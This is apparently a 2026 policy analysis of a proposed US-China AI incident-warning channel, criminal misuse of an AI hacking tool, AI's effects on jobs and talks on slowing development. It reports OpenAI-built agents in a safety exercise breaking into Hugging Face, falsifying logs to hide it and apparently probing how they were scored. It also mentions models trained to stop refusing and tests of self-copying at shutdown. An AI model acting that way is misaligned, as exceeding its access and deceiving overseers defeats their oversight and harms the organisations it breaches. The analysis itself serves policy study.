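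Earlier reports might have slowed the spread of ARTEX, an AI hacking tool. *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), which relies on the FBI and several security companies, traces the tool to an engineer who published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July. He took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by then other users had made more than 12,000 copies. A monthly exchange of misuse reports starting in August could have reached him when there were fewer copies.

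American officials would not want to send every case to Beijing. Amazon believes, with moderate confidence, that the activity it recorded came from several groups linked to China, and a report on them could show state hackers how investigators caught them. It would be safer to begin with criminals who are clearly after money, such as a Cambodia-based group that Microsoft has seen using ARTEX against banks. A shared form could record which model the criminals used, how they got past its safeguards and what stopped them, but leave out the victim's name and the investigators' methods.

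### From a company's discovery to its government

An urgent warning depends on someone noticing the incident, and the developer may not be the first to do so. VOA reports that in July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press coverage of it, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The developer of an open-weight model may never see any sign of an attack, in which case the first evidence comes from the victim or a security company. Amazon's decoy computers began recording ARTEX agents on 3 October, and Amazon published its findings almost six weeks later.

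Whoever discovers the incident then has to tell a government. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing laws require some of this reporting. California's frontier AI law of 2025 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. Its definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that harms nobody may not count. The state office that receives the reports also does not conduct diplomacy with China.

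China's rules require faster reporting but have a different gap. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. These duties fall on the organisation whose network suffers the incident, so a Chinese developer whose model was used to attack a hospital abroad might have no duty to report it under these rules. China's AI regulations also contain reporting duties, as RAND noted in 2025, but those concern services offered to the public in China.

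Long deadlines make warnings much less useful when attacks are automated. The security company CrowdStrike said a Chinese group called Vapor Panda used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA. A developer that discovered such a campaign on its first day could wait until it was over to report it and still meet California's 15-day deadline.

### Which incidents would qualify

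The governments also need to agree on which incidents warrant a warning. Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) reported that Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" at the New York talks in September for AI incidents that could affect national security. By November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he was describing prompt warnings from either side about serious incidents involving its own models. The first version could cover a criminal attack using a foreign model, but the second might leave the warning to the country where the model was made. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

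Triolo suggests using an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country as the trigger, because investigators could recognise it quickly. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. His example is a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its computers by accident. The table applies the four versions to the Hugging Face break-in and to an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health data portal.

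| Trigger | Hugging Face | Australian health portal |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on national security (Bessent, September) | Arguable | Arguable for Australia, unlikely for China |
| Serious incident involving the sender's own models (Bessent, November) | Probably | Probably |
| Unauthorised access by an agent in either country (Triolo) | Yes, in the United States | No, because the portal was in neither country |
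| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | Probably not |

China would have had a practical reason to want a warning about the Hugging Face break-in. Chinese developers distribute their models through the site and would have needed to know whether the agents had altered any files. But OpenAI could not have explained the break-in before 20 July, a week after it ended. Beijing would have learned from a warning that day whose agents were responsible, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public four days earlier.

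The delay would have been more dangerous if the target had been Chinese. Investigators in Beijing might have found American AI agents inside an important network on 11 July and waited nine days for an explanation. They would not have guessed the attack's purpose from the break-in alone. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, concluded in August that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the exercise was scored.

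Triolo's trigger would have covered both this imagined case and the real break-in, but on its own it is too broad for urgent warnings. ARTEX attacks also involve autonomous agents, and Vapor Panda alone breached about 13 targets a day. Chan's trigger would produce fewer warnings, but they could come too late, since agents may spend days inside a network before they damage anything. The two governments could require an urgent warning if an agent has entered the other country's critical infrastructure, or if its operator cannot stop it and it may reach the other country. Other break-ins could go into routine reports.

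The Australian case also shows that a bilateral threshold is not enough when an incident affects a third country. Washington would need to warn Canberra first, and a system covering every affected country would require a wider agreement, which the US administration would probably resist. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

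### Who would send the warning, and what it would contain

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House announced the channel without a starting date. By mid-November, neither government had named the people who would staff it. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. In the United States, CAISSI has the relevant knowledge but few resources. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) handles attacks on American networks, but it has lost many staff and has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years. China's internet regulator already receives incident reports, but several other agencies would want a say in what it tells Washington.

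Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, can reach their presidents quickly, but they need specialists to interpret server logs. Each side therefore needs a technical office that can send a first message without waiting for ministers to approve the wording. The offices would also have to work at night, because Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter and normal working hours in the two capitals don't overlap.

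Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The type of incident affects which country should send the first message. An accident may involve loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators cannot readily stop it. In that case, the developer's country knows most and has to admit a mistake. In a deliberate attack, the victim's country usually knows most and is asking for help.

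The message can be short, but it should include when the incident began, which systems it has affected, which model is involved, whether the activity is continuing and what the sender is doing to stop it. It should also include technical details that the recipient can check, such as the addresses of the computers making the connections. A denial that the government ordered the attack is not enough, because a government that had ordered one would also deny it. Researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would "assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway", The Straits Times reported.

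A warning can still change what the other side believes. Suppose Beijing assumes that, of 100 possible break-ins by American AI agents, half are accidents and half are deliberate attacks. It expects Washington to send a prompt, detailed warning after 40 of the 50 accidents, and a similar warning as cover after 10 of the 50 attacks. Of the 50 break-ins that come with a warning, 10 are deliberate, so a warning lowers Beijing's estimate of the chance that a break-in was deliberate from 50 to 20 per cent. If Beijing expected Washington to send cover warnings after 30 of the 50 attacks, its estimate would fall only to 43 per cent. A warning is more believable if it includes details that would expose a real operation, because a government would be reluctant to reveal them as cover.

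The absence of a warning also affects what the other side believes. In the first example, Washington sends no warning after 10 accidents and 40 deliberate attacks, so the chance that an incident was deliberate rises to 80 per cent if no warning comes. Once the channel works, a company that takes nine days to recognise its own agents could therefore make its government look guilty. The two sides could reduce that danger by sending a preliminary message saying only that an incident may involve their systems and that they are checking.

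EconoTimes noted that public statements leave open what happens after an alert. At a minimum, the recipient should confirm receipt, compare the details with its own records and warn organisations at risk. It could also ask for help. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in at the company, which Wei (2026) cited in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* as a reason for countries to cooperate. Sisson proposed alerting the two leaders almost at once to incidents that affect the command of nuclear weapons or similarly critical infrastructure.

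### Criminals, a Chinese model and an American hospital

Suppose a criminal gang downloads a Chinese open-weight model, trains it to stop refusing harmful requests, and uses it to attack an American hospital through rented servers in a third country. The gang locks the hospital's records and demands a ransom. Investigators find traces of a Chinese model and a Chinese-made hacking tool, but they can't identify the attackers from either. According to Freedom Bunker, Microsoft has linked ARTEX both to the financially motivated group in Cambodia and to a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state.

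American officials could easily blame Beijing too soon. In November Bessent said that Iran had used "a Chinese model" in cyberattacks that disabled refrigeration at French supermarkets. He offered no evidence for the link, and Chinese state media denied it. Even if he was right about the model, it is impossible to tell who is running an open-weight model from the country where it was developed.

| | Could usefully tell the other | Would withhold |
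|---|---|---|
| Washington | When the attack began, the servers' addresses, samples of the malware, the account for ransom payments, and that it has not blamed the Chinese government | How its agencies traced the servers, which suspects they are watching, and any flaw without a fix |
| Beijing | Whether the same servers have attacked Chinese networks, whether Chinese companies sold the gang services, and what the model's developer knows about altered versions | How it monitors networks, any contact between the gang and its security services, and unrelated customers' data |

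The developer probably could not identify the gang, since anyone can download the model and pass on a copy, but it could help investigators recognise the model and its altered versions. Beijing's most useful contribution would be evidence that the same servers had attacked Chinese hospitals. American investigators could compare the times and malware samples with their own. If the gang was also extorting money from Chinese hospitals, it would be less likely that it worked for the Chinese government. The US government could then treat the attack as a crime while it looked for the people responsible.

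The warning would probably come too late for the first hospital. The FBI found that some ARTEX attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. But a gang working at Vapor Panda's pace would breach about 25 more targets in two days, so a warning two days earlier could help many organisations block the servers. The two governments would also need the country hosting the servers to shut them down or preserve the evidence, and each could send it the same request.

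Washington could share some details even if it suspected that Beijing was behind the gang. After demanding a ransom, the gang knows that the hospital has discovered the attack, and it already knows its own servers' addresses. Sending those addresses to Beijing would reveal little, provided investigators had first copied any evidence the gang might destroy. Explaining how the Americans found a hidden server would be much more sensitive.

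Software flaws are harder to handle. Amazon says that AI agents used by China-linked hackers found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a medical imaging program (Kovacs, 2026, *Amazon*). If the gang had used such a flaw, hospitals in both countries might be in danger, but a full description would show Chinese hackers how to attack every hospital that had not repaired it. Washington could first advise Chinese hospitals to disconnect the program, then send the technical details once the maker had published a fix. A skilled hacker would learn where to look from even that advice, so Washington should send it at the same time as it warns American hospitals.

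### Unanswered calls and disputed intentions

A communication channel can fail when the two governments most need it. During the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart through the Defense Telephone Link, a line set up for such emergencies, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks an AI hotline could also go unused during a politically sensitive incident. The two governments agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

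An AI warning could avoid part of the problem because it can be a written message. A defence minister who takes a call during a crisis has to respond on the spot and may fear looking weak, but a technical office can receive a message automatically and use the information even if its leaders refuse to talk. Regular tests would show whether the system worked and make a sudden silence easier to notice. Beijing could still order its staff to ignore the messages, and a tariff dispute might interrupt the channel if it is put under the trade talks. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful during periods of tension if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

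The 2015 promise by Obama and Xi on commercial cyber-theft failed for another reason. It covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. A government could steal the same file for military purposes without breaking the promise, and outsiders could rarely prove which purpose it had. The security company FireEye did report in June 2016 that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, so the promise cannot have been the only cause.

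The US and China can warn each other of an incident without first establishing intent. If an agent enters a power company's network without permission, both sides can check the access and the damage in the company's records, so they can send and answer a warning before they agree on who was responsible. Intent would still matter when a government decided whether to retaliate, so the first message should contain facts that the other side can check.

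Attribution often depends on secret intelligence, which limits what either side can prove. In August the US Justice Department and FBI seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms and said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had operated them. China's foreign ministry replied that the statement lacked evidence, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) in the state newspaper *Global Times*. The ministry also accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center and complained that Washington had never responded. Each government could release more evidence but might lose the source that provided it. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish, which would make the remaining sources even more valuable.

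The incident channel is poorly suited to handling suspected espionage. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* describes a December case in which American officials suspected hackers tied to China of using ARTEX to enter networks used by the CIA and FBI. China's embassy denied that China supports hacking and called for more international cooperation on cybersecurity. If the suspicion is correct, warning Beijing would mostly reveal to the people responsible what the Americans had discovered. Chinese investigators might be able to help if the suspicion is wrong, but American officials would have to decide whether that possibility justified the risk.

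### Cooperation between police forces

Police in the two countries have sometimes exchanged useful information despite poor relations. In 2017 American investigators gave Chinese police a lead about people selling the opioid fentanyl to buyers in the United States. In November 2019 a court in the Chinese city of Xingtai convicted nine people and gave one of them a suspended death sentence. The suspects were private criminals and the lead gave Chinese police something specific to investigate, and both features would also help in ransomware cases.

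The wider record of counternarcotics cooperation is less reassuring. China placed all fentanyl-related drugs under control in May 2019, and direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the United States then fell sharply. Traffickers responded by sending Chinese chemicals to Mexico, where gangs made the drug. Criminals who lost access to one AI model could similarly switch to another, and more quickly. China also suspended counternarcotics cooperation after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 and resumed it only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. A similar suspension of AI warnings would leave both countries without them for more than a year.

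At Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi said that cooperation on narcotics, the repatriation of illegal immigrants, and telecommunications and online fraud had brought positive results, according to Global Times. The newspaper gave no figures for arrests, seizures or money recovered, so his statement is stronger evidence that Beijing wants this cooperation to continue than that it has worked. Of these areas, fraud is the closest to AI misuse because it also involves private criminals, foreign servers and cross-border payments. The police officers who already handle fraud investigations could also take a ransomware case like the hospital attack, with the first warning sent through the incident channel.

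## Why agreement on misuse may not extend to automation's economic effects or the pace of development

A gang that locks hospital records gives neither government anything it wants, so both gain when police stop it. Automation is harder to agree on, because machines that put people out of work also make a country's goods cheaper and its companies more profitable. Similarly, faster AI development raises the danger that developers will lose control of their systems, but it could also give either country a lead over the other.

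### Effects at home and effects across borders

If an insurance company in Ohio uses AI to process claims and stops hiring clerks, young people there lose a way into work. The remaining clerks may earn less, and more of the company's income goes to its owners. If the US government neglects these workers, it mainly harms its own citizens. It can respond with training, unemployment insurance or a tax on profits, whatever China does. An agreement with China would add little, because Chinese policy hardly affects how much of the insurer's profit the US can tax or how it spends the money.

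American and Chinese companies compete for the same customers, so automation in one country can affect the other. In a hypothetical example, an American and a Chinese factory each employ 1,000 people and sell a million components a year. Automation halves the workers needed per component and lowers the price of components. If only one factory automates, it takes 60 per cent of the other's sales. The table shows the effects on the American factory.

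| Which factory automates | American workers | American sales |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 1.0 million |
| Only the American | 800 | 1.6 million |
| Only the Chinese | 400 | 0.4 million |
| Both | 500 | 1.0 million |

A government that cared only about jobs at the factory would hold off on automating as long as its rival did, since automating first would eliminate 200 jobs. That is an assurance game, like the one over safeguards. But the extra 600,000 sales also bring profits, tax revenue and market share. A government that values these more than the 200 jobs does better by automating, whether or not its rival does. If both governments think this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each ends up with its original sales and half its jobs.

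It is less clear that the US and Chinese governments should regret automation in both countries. Buyers in both get cheaper components, and some of the people who lose their jobs will find other work. A government that expects this to happen quickly may prefer automation even if its rival automates too, in which case there is no dilemma to negotiate over. A government that expects long unemployment might want both countries to slow down, but it would lose sales by slowing down alone.

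Taxes raise a similar problem. Both countries pay for much of their social insurance with contributions on wages, so a factory that halves its payroll also pays in about half as much. Either government could tax the owners' higher profits instead, but if its rate is much higher than in other countries, the owners may build their next factory elsewhere. A treaty on tax rates would reduce that risk, although each government would still gain by quietly offering companies better terms.

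An agreement to slow automation would also be very hard to verify. Inspectors could not easily tell whether a company had bought fewer robots because of the agreement or because demand for its products had fallen. Automation of clerical work by software would be even harder to monitor, because there would be less equipment to count.

Some domestic policies for workers affect competition abroad. Retraining paid for by general taxation barely changes an exporter's prices, but a rule that makes companies keep workers they no longer need directly raises an exporter's costs. A government considering such a rule therefore has reason to care what its rival does, though it can offer retraining without consulting its rival.

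### What has happened to jobs so far

The most closely watched American figures come from ADP, which handles payrolls for millions of workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI up to June 2026, but they did find a widening gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

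Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people use it more as an aid. Young workers' employment has fallen most in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which language models reproduce well.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology companies and account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

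*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which uses a US government household survey, also finds fewer young people in exposed clerical and customer-facing jobs. Unemployment among young people in these occupations did not rise, which fits a fall in hiring better than widespread layoffs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found slower junior hiring at British companies with high exposure to AI. It also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment.

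In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) used job advertisements because China largely lacks the payroll records and occupational databases that American economists use. They collected 752.6 million advertisements from five recruitment platforms and scored tasks from 0 to 1 by how far a language model could take them over. Between late 2023 and early 2026, occupations made up mostly of high-scoring tasks declined relative to others.

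Java developers score about 0.64 on this scale and delivery riders about 0.15. On the average trend, an occupation with the developers' score would have lost about 48 per cent of its share of job advertisements relative to one with the riders' score. Individual occupations varied widely around the trend, with a correlation of only −0.25. Tasks declined less, by about 33 per cent for the same difference in exposure. According to Chen and colleagues, exposed occupations shrank, but the mix of tasks within the surviving ones hardly changed.

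A weak economy could explain much of this. Sales jobs, for example, fell sharply, as they often do when customers spend less. Chen and colleagues found that job advertisements overall still shifted away from exposed work when they excluded property, construction and software, three industries with their own problems. Even so, they describe their results as equally consistent with an economic downturn.

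Official Chinese figures show high youth unemployment but no sudden jump. World Journal's *因應AI搶飯碗 中國開發相關新職缺管控失業* gives a rate of 18 per cent for non-students aged 16 to 24 in September 2026, up 0.3 percentage points from a year earlier. Overall urban unemployment was 5.2 per cent. The Straits Times' *As employment pressures grow, China turns to AI to create new jobs* (2026) reports that a record 12.7 million graduates were due to enter the labour market this year and that the government had set its lowest growth target since 1991.

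Young people looking for a first office job may therefore face the same difficulty in both countries, but the evidence does not establish this. The American researchers counted people on payrolls, while the Chinese researchers counted job advertisements, which employers can repeat or leave up without hiring anyone.

### How the two governments have responded

China's government is pushing companies to adopt AI quickly. In August 2025 it launched "AI Plus", a programme to spread the technology through nearly every industry. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, wants use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The programme also called for more training in AI skills and stronger assessment of the risks to jobs, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*.

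More detailed guidelines followed on 23 October 2026. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* reported that they contain 18 tasks in six areas, from creating jobs to monitoring unemployment. *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) describes an "unemployment buffer period" in which companies that introduce AI on a large scale should warn affected employees and help them retrain or find other work. The guidelines favour AI in dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs and advise caution in labour-intensive industries.

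Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, considers this an important change. She said in a China Daily report, relayed by the Egyptian news site El Balad, that policy used to let technology advance first and leave the labour market to adapt, whereas the government now plans for jobs from the start. However, EFE's *China pide cautela al sustituir trabajadores por IA* (2026) noted that the guidelines set no general obligations or deadlines for companies. Local officials also have to promote AI to help meet national adoption targets while the government tries to create more than 12 million urban jobs a year.

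Chinese courts have given employees firmer protection. A technology company in Hangzhou employed a man surnamed Zhou to check language models' answers, until the models took over the work. The company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* explains that Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a relocation or merger. In April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled that replacing someone with AI did not qualify and that the 40 per cent pay cut was not a reasonable offer. A Beijing arbitration panel had already decided a similar case in favour of a map data collector, because adopting AI was the company's own choice.

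These decisions make dismissal more expensive but do not stop a company from automating. It can move people to comparable jobs, pay them more to leave or wait for them to retire. KIOS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) points out that a slow economy has squeezed companies' profits, which gives them good reason to look for such ways around the rulings. The rulings also do not help graduates whom companies never hire, who would be in more danger than existing employees if Chinese employers adjust as American ones seem to, mainly by hiring fewer young people.

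American employees have much weaker protection. In almost every state, an employer can dismiss an employee for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, and no general federal law forbids replacing someone with software. The federal WARN Act requires most companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, but it does not require them to retrain anyone. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed creating a hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effects on work and using existing funds to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI.

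Some US states require more of employers than federal law does. New York requires 90 days' notice from companies with as few as 50 employees, and since March 2025 it has asked them whether automation, including AI, contributed to the layoffs. New Jersey makes large employers pay severance in a mass layoff. A Chinese company that follows the new guidelines would do more for its workers than American law requires, but the guidelines are only recommendations, while American notice periods are legally binding.

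Neither government has made its measures depend on the other's. China's advice on labour-intensive industries also suggests that a government will sometimes try to slow automation unilaterally if it worries more about unemployment than lost sales. There are no binding rules, so it is too early to tell whether Chinese companies will accept those losses.

### A Board of Trade for goods

The cross-border effects are a matter for trade negotiators. After the May summit the two governments set up a Board of Trade, through which each plans to lower barriers on about $30 billion of the other's products. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that the board would deal with a fairly small set of "non-sensitive" goods. He expected these to be consumer and low-tech products from China, and energy, farm and medical products from the United States, according to The Business Times' *Bessent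 hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the board held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its farm working group is due to meet soon.

A tariff on a toaster is the same whether people or robots assembled it. If automation made Chinese toasters much cheaper, the board could discuss the tariff on them, but nothing the two governments have announced would let it discuss how fast the factories automate. The goods Greer described also don't include services. An AI system in one country could do the work of bookkeepers in the other without anything passing through customs.

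The United States has usually responded to cheap foreign manufactured goods with tariffs. In September it was preparing new tariffs over what it considered excess manufacturing capacity in other countries, but it delayed the announcement until after Xi's visit. More automated factories would add to that capacity. The United States would probably respond with another tariff, which would protect some American jobs by shifting the job losses to the exporting country.

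### The case for discussing jobs anyway

Some Chinese scholars see employment as a good subject for cooperation between the two governments. Xiao divides AI risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and "systemic risks", and puts employment, retraining, education and the protection of children in the last group. She thinks this group may be the least politically sensitive and therefore the easiest on which to show goodwill. Sun Chenghao also lists employment among the subjects he proposes for cooperation, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

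Their case is strong for automation's domestic effects. Neither country loses market share by telling the other which training courses worked, and neither scholar proposes that a government slow automation. Officials can also more easily defend a meeting about helping laid-off clerks than one about methods for testing a cyberweapon.

Labour statistics would be the easiest thing to share. Each country could publish quarterly figures on the hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in an agreed list of occupations. If hiring fell in the occupations exposed to AI in both countries, despite their different interest rates, property markets and dismissal laws, AI would become a more likely cause. Researchers already measure exposure in similar ways, since the Chinese scores agree fairly well with the leading published ones (correlations of 0.73 to 0.79).

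The two countries should not base the comparison on job titles alone. Chen and colleagues found that Chinese advertisements for production workers score about 0.17 at the lowest wages, where the work is mostly assembly, and about 0.48 at high wages, where it includes keeping quality records and coordination. The two countries would need to compare tasks as well as occupations, or they could mistake a difference in job titles for an effect of AI.

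Sharing retraining results could save more money. A course's job placement rate can overstate its effect. If 60 out of 100 laid-off clerks find work after a course, but 55 out of 100 similar clerks find work without it, the course has helped only five. At $5,000 a place, each additional job has cost $100,000. Officials rarely publicise such results, so an exchange that included failures would give each side information it could not easily find elsewhere. China could also compare cities that try the unemployment buffer period with cities that do not, and American states considering longer notice periods could use the results.

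Employment figures can embarrass a government, though. China stopped publishing youth unemployment in August 2023, after it reached a record high, and resumed in January 2024 with a series that excludes students. Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. University economists could start with public figures, and the two governments could add unpublished data later. Sharing data would be useful, but the gains would be small compared with those from preventing a biological attack, and it would not change the competition for export markets.

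### Loss of control and the pace of development

Both governments endorse human control of AI, but they are much less willing to slow development so that control can keep up. In September several leaders of American AI companies called for a slower pace, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. China's foreign ministry dismissed such proposals as "fear-mongering", The Business Times reported. Trump has rejected global rules, and Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the race.

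Some Chinese experts take the danger of loss of control seriously, though the foreign ministry's remark might suggest otherwise. Analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations warned in May that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance. Cai Cuihong and Sun Chenghao both named loss of control as a subject for cooperation.

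A government can test for loss of control without slowing AI development. It wants its own country's AI agents to stop when told to, so the tests are worth running even if the other side never reciprocates. The results are also of little use to a rival as a weapon, so Guest and Williams favour technical exchanges on such tests, despite some risk of helping developers build more capable agents.

Both countries have something to contribute. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested whether models copy themselves when facing shutdown, and American investigators have studied how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Xiao suggests a joint technical working group on malfunctions that would meet regularly and cover evaluation methods, expectations for pre-release testing, and responsible release practices. The group could also oversee parallel tests of an open-weight model.

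A pause in development would require far more than an agreement on misuse. CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers secretly continued at their usual speed, the lead would disappear in eight months. Half of it would be gone if the US government took four months to notice. Inspectors would need access to data centres in both countries to detect a breach that quickly.

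Chinese officials would have a different objection, which is that a pause could favour the United States even if both sides honoured it. China would stay eight months behind during the pause. American companies could meanwhile continue buying the advanced chips that US export rules keep out of China, and resume development with a larger lead.

Plan A is a proposed deal in which the US and China would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see it as a covert way to contain China's rise. Supporters of such deals often cite nuclear arms control, but Kimmel points out that China now appears to be building towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it has fewer weapons. If it took the same approach to AI, Beijing would be more open to limits after it had caught up.

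A pause would be easier to agree on if both governments believed that pressing ahead endangered them. For example, pressing ahead alone might give a government an advantage worth 2 but add a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would do it harm worth 40. The expected loss of 4 exceeds the gain, so the government would do better to hold back as long as its rival did. If the rival pressed ahead, most of the danger would exist anyway and holding back might achieve little. With these payoffs, the two countries would be in an assurance game, in which talks can help.

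Shared tests could give both sides evidence about how large that danger is. A Chinese official is more likely to believe a result that Chinese testers have reproduced than a warning from an American company that wants to protect its lead. But if the agents reliably obeyed in the tests, the results would weaken the case for a pause.

### Whether cooperation on one subject leads to others

Supporters of small first steps often hope that they will lead to larger ones. David Mitrany argued in *A Working Peace System* (1943) that countries could build peace by running practical services together, without first settling their political differences. Ernst Haas described "spillover" in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). After six European governments put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, some officials and business groups found that the arrangement worked better if cooperation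 extended to related fields. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made a simpler case for farm trade between the United States and China, telling Ng that an easy subject can produce results and build trust.

Some of this could happen in AI. Specialists who agree on how to report a test for misuse could use much of the same form for a test of self-replication, and the same people might run both. Technical work offers no similar path to slower automation or a pause in development, because two teams can agree on how to test an agent while their governments still want to be first to build the next one. The six European countries had also created a common authority that could bind them, which neither Washington nor Beijing would accept.

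A history of working together may not protect cooperation from other disputes. After Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended climate talks along with several military and law enforcement dialogues, even though climate change threatens both countries, has little to do with Taiwan and had been the subject of joint work for years. China resumed the climate talks after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, but counternarcotics cooperation resumed only after the two presidents met again a year later. Experience of working together may have helped the climate negotiators restart sooner, but it had not prevented the suspension.

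Kimmel cites earlier crises that led to a major pullback from contact, including NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American surveillance aircraft with a Chinese jet in 2001. Disputes have therefore spread from one subject to another at least as readily as cooperation has. A crisis over Taiwan, tariffs or spying could disrupt a dialogue on AI misuse even if all the participants agreed about AI.

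The United States also tested the relationship with its chip rule of 16 November 2026. It already bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in foreign data centres. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre later starts using them for such customers.

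Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removed a Biden-era control on exports of the strongest models' weights. The rule therefore makes it harder for Chinese companies to train powerful models but does nothing to stop criminals from obtaining one. Its main purpose is to protect the American lead, a subject the AI dialogue leaves out. Greer said in September that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI.

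Mint reported that Bessent's Treasury Department wrote the rule with the National Security Council. Bessent, who is in charge of the AI dialogue, thus helped restrict Chinese developers' computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Six months of contact on AI safety had not made the US government more willing to give Chinese developers access to chips.

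But Beijing did not respond as it had in 2022. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, yet Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, and the Chinese account of their meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option. If she is right, the dialogue survived because Beijing wanted Trump to stop adding export controls, and trust built in the AI talks mattered little.

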